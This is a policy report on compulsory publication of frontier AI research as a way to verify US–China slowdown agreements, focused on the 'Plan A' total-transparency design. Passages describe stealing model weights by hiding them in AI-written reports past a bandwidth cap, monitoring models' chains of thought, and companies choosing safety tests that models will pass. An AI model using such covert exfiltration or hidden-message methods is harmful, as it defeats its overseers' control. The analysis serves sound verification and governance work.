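# Compulsory publication versus secrecy as a way to verify frontier AI development

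## What do AI companies keep secret, and why would rivals need to check?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the research that produces them. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems and keep much of the research secret. Compulsory publication would legally require developers to make their research methods and results public. Its supporters see it as a form of verification, a way for the parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping their promises without having to trust them. If everyone's research is public, a state or company that breaks an agreement to limit AI development will find it harder to hide the violation. The obvious objection is that publication also gives the methods to everyone outside the agreement.

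In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would do this by slowing research, forcing AI labs to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. One version of that openness is total research transparency, under which nearly all frontier research becomes public but the trained systems stay private.

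### What there is to disclose

An AI company has several kinds of secret, and a rival would gain something different from each.

Algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run AI better, and it can often be described briefly. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's large language models, in a single conference paper. An employee can memorize such an insight and leave with it. A rival that learns it can immediately apply it to chips it already owns, and the company that had the idea cannot take it back.

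Code and experiment records are bulkier, and include the programs that train a model, the settings of each run and the results, both successful and failed. A rival with this material could reproduce a method instead of reinventing it, and avoid wasting money and computing time on approaches that had already failed. An outsider could also use it to work out what a company is trying to do next.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy can run the system without paying to train it, and can train it further to remove its safeguards. That makes the weights the most valuable thing to steal. They reveal much less about how the developer produced them, which is why some companies publish their weights but keep their methods secret.

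Access to data centers carries different risks from access to information that can be copied. Inspectors could count chips and measure power use, but a data center's capacity and location are themselves sensitive, and a hostile visitor might plant equipment or look for a way to reach the model weights. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which even basic information about computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets.

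Compulsory publication mainly covers the insights and the records. It need not include model weights, and states could open data centers to inspectors without publishing anything.

### Why an agreement needs checking

Suppose two rivals agree that neither will train a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Analysts often use the H100 as a yardstick, and other chips can be converted into "H100-equivalents." If a large run achieves 40 percent of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. That many chips, with their servers and cooling, draw tens of megawatts. A party with only 3,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to do the same run.

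Breaking this rule requires a large physical operation, but the other side still has to find it. If one party keeps to the cap while the other secretly trains with ten times as much compute, the cheater ends up with the stronger system, and the honest party may find out too late to catch up. Both know this before they sign, so a government that cannot tell whether its rival complies has a reason to cheat as well, or never to sign.

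A party could cheat in several ways. It could run a covert project in an undeclared data center, underreport the size of a run, or split one run into stages and report each as if it stood alone. California's frontier AI law, which uses the same 10^26 figure to decide which models it covers, addresses splitting by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes toward the original total, but this rule only helps someone who can see the runs.

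The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outside checks are needed even if companies and governments report on themselves, and it regards computing power, or compute, as one of the most promising things to check. Compute is physical and measurable, frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, and a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. In one scheme the Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the firm that rents out the chips confirms the notice before it grants access. This works best when the developer doesn't own the chips. Google trains on its own hardware, and a secret state project probably would too, so between rival powers the scheme still needs outside inspection.

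The cap also doesn't account for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same number of operations, and this weakness matters more for the case for publication. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can stay under 10^26 operations and still pull ahead, and over the years a fixed cap would allow increasingly strong systems. A party that cares about what its rival's AI can do therefore wants to know about the rival's methods as well as its chips. Methods are much harder to observe, since anyone can copy them and they take up no physical space. Inspectors can't make up for this by examining a finished model, because the Board judges current tools for studying a model's inner workings inadequate for that. It says that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own systems.

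### What companies publish now

Until about 2020 the leading companies described their methods in some detail. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its number of layers and the mix of text it learned from. OpenAI withheld all of these from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

Google DeepMind, the lab most associated with open publication, has also become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which draws on the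 same reporting, some papers are never published, including some with sensitive details of Google's Gemini models or comparisons in which Gemini does badly.

These accounts come from unnamed staff, so the exact rules are uncertain, but DeepMind's employment terms are consistent with the accounts. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some departing employees out of the industry for up to a year, in some senior cases on full pay. A six-month embargo and a year of paid leave only delay the spread of an idea, but DeepMind presumably thinks the delay is worth paying for.

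*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual series, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, examining one flagship model from each. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Much of that fall could come from a harder test, because the team replaced or rewrote all but nine of the questions. Stanford HAI, the university institute that presented the results, gives the same caution, but it also reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, a much larger drop than the average.

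The level of the scores is more informative than the trend. Thirty-four of the questions concern how a company built its model, including where the data came from, how much compute the final run and earlier experiments used, what the training stages were, and whether outsiders can get the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of those 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The only item that a large majority of companies disclosed was who supplied their compute. Training compute, which a cap would limit, is among the topics on which Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its figure in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but withheld it in 2025.

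Releasing weights does not fix this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let the public download the flagship models that the index examined, yet they averaged only 30 out of 100. IBM scored 95, including all 34 points on how it built its model. The index team concludes that openness is largely a matter of corporate choice. That seems right but incomplete, because IBM is not competing to build frontier models and has less to lose by disclosing its methods. The index also leaves out most of what would worry a rival, because it covers released models and not systems that a company trains and uses only internally.

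### What the law makes them publish

American law has so far focused on safety plans. California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models above the 10^26 threshold and have yearly revenue over $500 million. The text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Most of the other details required at release are basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

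Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest developers also send the office regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In published documents, a company may redact trade secrets if it describes the kind of material it removed and explains why.

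SB 53 does not require companies to describe how they trained their models. According to a legislative summary at CalMatters, an older California law does require developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, but not about their training methods.

New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois law goes furthest, because from 2028 it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the findings, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. But the auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, so a company could pass every audit and still keep all its algorithmic insights secret.

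Congress had passed no comprehensive federal AI law by September 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* covers this arrangement in a comparison of nine state, European and industry frameworks. The duties common to all nine are to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess risks and reduce them. A draft House bill, also from June 2026, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

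These laws have a different purpose from verification between rivals. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report by John Bailey, praises mandated transparency because it holds developers to their own safety commitments. This requires the public to see the commitments and some evidence about whether developers keep them, but not the training code.

The European Union's rules cover research methods but do not require companies to publish them. Under Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the website SpringLex, providers of general-purpose models must document their training methods and techniques, their main design choices and the reasons for those choices. The documentation must also include the model's architecture and number of parameters, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A code of practice that the EU issued in July 2025 provides a standard *Model Documentation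 Form* for this information. Companies that build products on a model automatically receive the parts meant for them, but the EU's AI Office must request its parts and state a legal basis and purpose for the request.

The European public gets only a summary of the training content, for which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This gap may be more serious for verification, because a rival would most want to know about that stage. European companies and their competitors already write down a good deal about their methods for a regulator, but neither the EU nor the three American states require them to show it to each other.

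### Terms from cryptography

This report compares frontier AI with cryptography, the science of secret communication, because both involve mathematical knowledge with military value that a few people can develop and anyone can copy. Governments tried to keep cryptography secret, then tried reviewing papers before publication, and open design eventually became normal. There is a record of how each approach turned out.

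A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. A key is the secret information the method needs. In one ancient cipher, the writer shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. Cryptanalysis is the work of reading messages without the key. The shift cipher is easy to break because the English alphabet allows only 25 useful shifts, and a reader can try them all. Modern ciphers have far too many possible keys for that, so a cryptanalyst has to look for a flaw in the mathematics or in how someone used the cipher.

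With an ordinary cipher, sender and receiver must share a key in advance, which is awkward if they have never met. Public-key encryption avoids this by giving each person two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key can decrypt it. The scheme depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant but may be unable to recover them from the product.

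Kerckhoffs's principle dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a system should cause its users no trouble if the enemy steals it, meaning that it should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the assumption more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Designing this way is practical because a method shared by many people and machines tends to leak, and replacing it can take years, while changing a key takes moments.

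Security specialists criticize systems that depend on hiding how they work as "security by obscurity". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) add in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that hiding a well-built design can still make an attacker's job harder, because the attacker must first work out what the design is. The danger is in relying on concealment as the main defense and losing the outside scrutiny that would have found the flaws.

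## How would compulsory publication of AI research work?

Total research transparency is the most detailed design for compulsory publication so far. It is part of Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a year-by-year scenario. In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence, and every frontier developer then has to do its research openly. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

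Daniel Kokotajlo said in a podcast interview that companies should "basically publish everything" about how they train models (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes the idea more exactly in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, anyone may see what a company's own researchers can see and run the experiments they can run.

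### Two kinds of data center

The design first separates the hardware that makes new models from the hardware that serves customers. Only R&D data centers may train frontier models or run the experiments that lead to them. Inference data centers run finished models for the public, including chatbots, most AI agents and the software that controls robots. Customers can send any request, but these data centers may run only approved models, and only verified output from those models may leave.

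AI companies would still own and operate their machines. An R&D site would be a campus where several companies have data centers side by side. American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, would check that every company's machines log what they do. AI systems that do AI research would also have to run on these campuses, so their work would enter the same logs as human researchers' work.

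Governments can only make a company publish research they know about, so Plan A has to find the chips first. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post whose author wrote small parts of the scenario, describes how the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones through sales records and power use, and move them all to sites that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

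### What the public could see and do

Each campus sorts its information into three databases. An opaque internal database holds the model weights, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it runs, and some of the training data and settings. No human, including the company's own staff, can look inside it. Researchers can still experiment on a model by submitting jobs to the machines that hold the weights.

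A transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning that AI systems produce as they work. People inside the security boundary can read it, and outsiders can request any part of it. Requested material goes into a transparent public database, which records everything that enters or leaves the campus and is free for anyone to read. A university group that wanted to know why a company had changed its training method could request the code. It could also pay for an AI on the campus to read thousands of experiment logs and send out a two-page report, which would then be public too.

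The channel out of the campus carries only about 1 megabyte per second, and users bid for access in a continuous auction. That is a lot of text by human standards, but if 100,000 AI agents on a campus each wrote 50 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) a second, they would produce 20 megabytes a second, 20 times what the channel can carry. The public record would therefore contain only the extracts that somebody had thought to request.

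Because anything bought at the auction immediately becomes free to everyone, a buyer with little money will be tempted to wait for someone else to pay. A company with something embarrassing in its logs could also bid for the channel and fill it with trivia. An auction alone would not solve either problem, but governments could, for example by reserving part of the channel for universities and safety researchers.

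Outsiders would also have a right to buy computing time on the campus. They could use it to test a half-trained model, watch its error rate fall during training, or retrain a copy to see how its behavior changes. They would have the same access as the company's employees, which would not include handling the weights. This goes well beyond ordinary publication, because a reader who doubts a published result could rerun the experiment on the original model.

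Customers' conversations with AI systems would stay out of the public databases, but their privacy from governments is less certain. Operators would have to keep logs when customers use AI for dangerous work, such as building robots or research relevant to engineered pandemics, and only models behind the frontier could run without any record. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan caps record-free use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and allows up to 100 billion for other use. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share.

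### What 1 megabyte per second lets through

The cap on outgoing data is mainly meant to protect the weights, and it relies on the weights being far larger than a description of how to make them. At 1 megabyte per second, the channel can carry about 86 gigabytes a day. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief would need 23 days to send that out using the whole channel, or 6.3 years using 1 percent of it. A 50-kilobyte description of a new algorithm, about 8,000 words, would take a twentieth of a second to send over the full channel.

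Twenty-three days is not long, so the cap is not enough without the public log. Someone would probably notice three weeks of unexplained data in the log, so the thief would have to disguise the weights, perhaps by varying the wording of many AI-written reports in a pattern that an accomplice could decode. The protection therefore depends on how much hidden data ordinary traffic can carry, which nobody can measure until there is some traffic to study. But because the log keeps a free copy of everything, the accomplice could collect the hidden file without ever contacting the thief.

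Astral Codex Ten expects that removing weights over the network would take decades. For a 2-terabyte file, that is true only if the thief is limited to about 0.3 percent of the channel's capacity. Compression would shorten the transfer, since developers often run models at one byte per parameter or even half a byte, with some loss of quality. At half a byte, the trillion-parameter model would be 500 gigabytes and take about 19 months to transfer at 1 percent of capacity. If several campuses held copies of the same model and each had its own channel, a thief with access to all of them could transfer a different part from each. Old weights would also keep their value for longer than they do today, because Plan A deliberately slows their replacement by better models.

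According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Anthropic already uses limits like this as a security measure under ASL-3, one of the levels in its own safety policy. But a bandwidth cap restricts only one way of getting the weights out. Finished weights have to travel from the R&D campus to the inference data centers by a much faster route, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so guards would have to search everyone who leaves. The inference data centers also hold the weights, and they need to send out far more than 1 megabyte a second to serve their customers. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asks whether governments will be able to tell early on if they can prevent weight theft. He considers it "somewhat loadbearing" for the plan that they eventually agree on the answer.

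The cap does not stop algorithmic insights from leaving, and its designers don't expect it to, because they want algorithms to reach the public database almost immediately. A tighter limit would not stop them either, since the 50-kilobyte description would leave in 50 seconds even at a thousandth of the proposed speed.

### Why the authors prefer publication

The AI Futures Project compares total research transparency with three alternatives. It wants any option to let the American and Chinese governments verify compliance with an agreement without trusting each other, protect model weights from state hackers, and keep frontier models available to the public.

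| Option | What the public sees | New frontier training? | Are algorithms safe from rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | Yes | No |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports from inspectors | Yes | Partly |
| Algorithmic security (researchers stay sealed inside the site) | Almost nothing | Yes | Perhaps |
| Shutdown of large-scale AI research | No such research to see | No | No new ones to protect |

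It prefers the first option mainly because publication should lead to better decisions about safety. Under a slowdown agreement, governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to build yet, which training methods to ban, and whether to accept developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments meant to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the research stays secret, officials can get up-to-date technical advice only from employees of the companies they regulate. They could also let rival companies and selected academics see the research, but they would have to pick the right academics, and the companies would share an interest in light regulation. If the research is public, anyone who finds a mistake in a safety case can point it out.

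Cotra's account of her own work supports this. When METR recently assessed the risk that AI companies might lose control of their systems, it had to justify each question in advance by showing a clear connection to that risk, which ruled out requests as open as "describe your training process in detail." Because the companies could redact what they had shared, only a small team at METR could discuss the material for several months. Once the team could talk to other experts, those experts raised considerations it had missed. This is one evaluator's experience, and METR was relying on voluntary cooperation. Inspectors with legal powers could ask broader questions, though they would still have to know what to ask.

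*AI 2040* illustrates how public debate might influence a decision. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with a model that keeps learning after its release. Some researchers around the world object that a safety case based on tests before release means little if the model can pick up new abilities afterward. Chinese regulators see no problem, but the Americans want a ban. The two presidents take up the dispute, argue, and agree to prohibit the method in both countries. In this scenario, publication lets researchers raise concerns early, but the outcome depends on bargaining between the leaders.

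The authors also expect publication to make it harder for companies or governments to abuse their power, for example by secretly training a widely used model to favor its owner. They accept that publication would help covert projects, and guess very roughly that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak. They still choose publication because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. A government more worried about covert projects could accept the rest of their reasoning and still pick one of the more secretive options.

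Publication could also discourage some safety research. A company that has to publish every test in which its model misbehaves has a reason to run fewer tests, or to choose ones the model will pass. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls it "safety theater." The right to buy computing time would help, because outsiders could run the tests that a company avoided.

### Getting the United States and China to agree

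If only one country required publication, its rival could read that country's research without revealing its own. Plan A therefore makes publication part of an international agreement, under which each government regulates its own companies and both can see the results. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

The United States would give up more at the start because, as Cotra notes, it would be surrendering a large part of its lead in AI. Astral Codex Ten thinks China could agree because a country that is losing a race gains from an enforced tie. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China's leaders see themselves as losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots. The AI Futures Project concedes that China would have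 much less reason to sign if it caught up or did not think a gap of a few months mattered, but adds that the United States might then want a deal more.

Another objection in the critique is that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes. Once publication reveals a worrying experiment, the presidents can only threaten and bargain, and under Plan A each side could also destroy the other's computing capacity. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, and that even a loose deal would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but governments would probably want to know how they will resolve disagreements before they agree to publish their companies' most valuable research.

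Official talks are at a much earlier stage. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Neither step would require companies to publish anything.

### Trade secrets and the US Constitution

The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret, so a company that has to publish one permanently loses that protection. This would be a heavy loss for AI companies. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that they increasingly sue competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other intellectual property law gives AI technology little protection.

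The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved, and it sued over a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets count as property if state law protects them, and that whether disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The law promised confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so Monsanto could have a claim for data submitted in those years. It had no claim for data submitted later, because by then it knew the agency might disclose the data and submitted it anyway in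 return for permission to sell. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could only seek compensation, and the Court did not block the law.

An AI company's existing code and methods look more like the data from 1972 to 1978. The company developed them while the law protected its secrets, and it never agreed to hand them over. Congress could probably still order publication, but the government might owe compensation, and the leading companies would claim enormous sums. Requiring publication through a treaty with China would not avoid this problem, because a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

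The government could more easily compel publication of research that companies have not yet done. Congress could require a license for large training runs and make publication a condition, so that every developer knew the terms in advance. Two court rulings show that this might not survive a legal challenge. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of cigarette brands. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers could be expected to give up property, and it contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A government that wanted to license AI training on these terms would have to convince judges that permission to train frontier AI is a special benefit, like permission to sell dangerous pesticides.

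Companies could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, courts apply a lenient test when a law requires the disclosure of only factual and uncontroversial information. The test comes from *Zauderer*, a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Code and experiment logs are factual, but requiring a company to publish its entire working record would extend the precedent far beyond advertising.

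A current lawsuit is testing both arguments on a much weaker law, a California statute that requires only high-level summaries of training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in December 2025. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's complaint that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) he found xAI's property claim too general and abstract to be likely to succeed. On free speech, MLex (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, though the company had not shown that this was likely. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later, as Popular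 AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The ruling offers little support for total research transparency. xAI's property claim failed at this stage because the company did not identify particular secrets clearly enough, and a company ordered to publish all its code could easily identify them. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which this free-speech organization supports a law about data summaries, arguing that the public needs more information about how AI systems work. But the institute has not endorsed the publication of whole research programs.

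### Who would object

The authors themselves expect most of the leading AI companies, and many parts of the US executive branch, to oppose total research transparency. The companies would be helping their competitors catch up, and officials generally dislike giving a rival country information it could use against the US. Cotra, who would welcome the proposal, says it would require "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies," and she expects a more limited system based on outside auditors will have to suffice.

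A determined president could not settle the matter alone. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property and constitutional claims. He thinks *AI 2040* passes over this by imagining a president who can quickly get them all to comply. Larsen, the scenario's first-listed author, says the team is especially uncertain about the plan's treatment of American domestic governance, which is further outside their expertise.

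Some of the authors have since suggested less demanding first steps. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies log how they use their computing power and publish the totals for each purpose. In their example, research to make AI more capable takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. They warn that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. Companies would find this requirement much easier to accept, because the public would learn how much research they do but almost nothing about its content. For the same reason, the published totals would not help an outsider find a mistake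 in a safety case.

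## Could published research show that a rival is keeping an agreement?

If two countries publish nearly all their frontier AI research, each can look for violations in the work the other's developers disclose. This could be a good check on that work, but it is a much weaker way to detect secret work. The Soviet Union's biological weapons program shows how much work a country can hide.

### What many readers could catch

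AI 2040 argues that deceiving the public would be much harder to plan than deceiving officials. A company that wants to do an illegal or borderline training run on a monitored campus has to make its logs look innocent. If only a few overstretched government auditors read the logs, the company can learn what they usually check and prepare for that, but if the logs are published, it can't prepare for every analysis a stranger might try. The logs also stay public, so someone with a better method could re-examine them years later.

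In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests that researchers at competing companies would be especially useful readers, because they have the most relevant expertise and a reason to report a rival. She also thinks publication would allow looser rules. For example, many AI companies say they intend not to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble, but "too much" is hard to define in advance. If the training records were public, outsiders could see what a company had done and object if it broke the spirit of the rule. Several companies have already reported training on this reasoning by accident.

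Cotra contrasts this with METR's recent Frontier Risk Report, which relied on a fixed questionnaire. METR's contacts at each company passed the answers to lawyers and communications staff before METR received an official response. METR asked whether any model's design let it reason in something other than English, which would make its thinking much harder to monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said no. With total research transparency, anyone could check that answer against the code. A friend of Cotra's compared METR's position to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

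Secrecy was even tighter in a separate METR exercise, in which only one employee had access to a company's confidential information. For three weeks he had to keep his expression neutral in meetings with his own manager to avoid revealing how the exercise was going.

### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose ten auditors independently examine a violation and each has a 5 percent chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Now suppose a thousand outsiders independently examine the same evidence, each with a 0.5 percent chance, a tenth of an auditor's. The chance that at least one of them spots the violation is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or over 99 percent.

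That result depends on a thousand people reading the logs. If only a hundred do, they catch the violation 39 percent of the time, about as often as the ten auditors. Many outsiders may not bother, because the work is dull and each may assume that someone else is doing it.

The benefit of having many outsiders also depends on their mistakes being independent. Suppose half of all violations are so well disguised that no outsider would recognize them, and each outsider has a 1 percent chance of spotting any of the others. The average chance is still 0.5 percent, but the thousand outsiders now catch only about half of the violations, and a million more would not help. Shared blind spots are likely because the logs would be far too long for people to read, and most outsiders would search them with the same few AI models. A cheat could test its disguises on those models first.

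More readers also raise more false alarms. If each outsider has a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting an innocent training run, a thousand outsiders will produce about ten false reports for each innocent run. Someone has to investigate them all, and a genuine report could easily get lost among them.

A company could falsify its logs by recording a small test while its machines were doing something larger. Under Plan A, the auditors on each campus would have to catch this. Public review, even by a thousand readers, would therefore depend on the same kind of small inspection team it is supposed to improve on.

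Outsiders cannot spot work that never enters a log. If 30 percent of violations leave a trace in the public record, even perfect readers will catch at most 30 percent. The share that leaves a trace would probably fall as readers got better, because a government that expected the public to study its declared campuses closely would have more reason to cheat elsewhere.

### Checking that the record is complete

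Publication helps outsiders check that a country's declaration is true, but isn't enough to show that it is complete. A country might accurately describe 50 training runs and hide another. Outsiders need to know how many chips the country has and where they are to rule out a hidden run.

Suppose a country owns the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which provide 36.5 million chip-days of computing a year. A run of 10^26 operations, the cap in the earlier example, takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 8 percent of the total. If the published logs account for 95 percent of the chips' time, the remaining 5 percent is not enough for a run that size. If they account for only 85 percent, the remaining 15 percent is enough, and inspectors should ask what the chips were doing in that time.

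But this sum only works if the figure of 100,000 is right. If the country has another 10,000 chips in an undeclared building, it could complete a run at the cap in under ten months, and the published logs would still add up. Finding those chips requires information from outside the published record, which is why the chip count comes first in Plan A. The count would miss some chips, and the danger would then depend on how much a covert project could do with them.

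Publication might give a few indirect clues. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If every AI researcher normally published, a group of good ones who stopped would look suspicious. But a careful government would let those researchers keep publishing ordinary work as cover.

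### How much openness a country can afford

Opening up to outside checks can be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a mathematical model to work out when this danger makes an agreement impossible. In the model, one country may secretly arm, while the other watches it and can respond by attacking or building more weapons. A deal would spare both countries a war or an arms race, and the watching country can offer the other some of that benefit as a reward for not arming.

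Leaving out a discount for delayed payoffs, the deal deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. S is the saving from the deal, which is the most a cheat could lose. G is how much better off a country is after arming successfully than after being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. A cheat loses its reward if it fails and gets caught, and also if it succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious.

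Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10 percent. The deal then works only if monitoring detects at least a third of attempts. If λ rises to 20 percent, monitoring has to detect at least seven in eight. Publication could make a violation on a declared campus more likely to be detected, but it could also raise λ, a covert project's chance of success, by giving the project better methods.

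More monitoring also gives a rival more information it could exploit, such as the weak points of a military base. Beyond some level, the watching country would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal is possible only if deterring cheating requires no more transparency than the inspected country can safely allow. If monitoring revealed nothing useful to a rival, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

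They find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had earlier hidden most of its biological program until Saddam's son-in-law defected, so American intelligence agencies expected it to be good at hiding things, and the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. The arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, though this does not show that the trade-off caused all of that arming.

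AI research is a difficult case for this model because the training records that show compliance are themselves valuable secrets, whereas an inspector counting missiles might learn other secrets only by accident. But the model is about relative advantage, so two countries that publish equally good research would lose nothing to each other, while the country in the lead, at present the United States, would lose some of its advantage. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a secretive government that runs the relevant sites through its military than for a country with a free press and privately owned sites. China might therefore worry more about inspectors on its campuses, and the United States more about publishing its algorithms.

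Governments sometimes accept intrusive checks. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman finds in her later book that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

### Niels Bohr's open world

The physicist Niels Bohr argued early on that openness between rivals could prevent an arms race. He joined the American-British atomic bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, and he wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it. Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* describes how Bohr took the idea to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944. Churchill hardly let him explain it. Roosevelt seemed to like it, but soon afterward he and Churchill agreed to have Bohr investigated in case he was leaking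 secrets to the Russians.

Bohr publicly told the full story in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He called for an "open world" in which every country could learn about conditions and technical projects in every other, including military preparations. He thought openness was worth offering even if the other side refused, because a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. A refusal to publish AI research would be weaker evidence, since companies have commercial reasons for secrecy.

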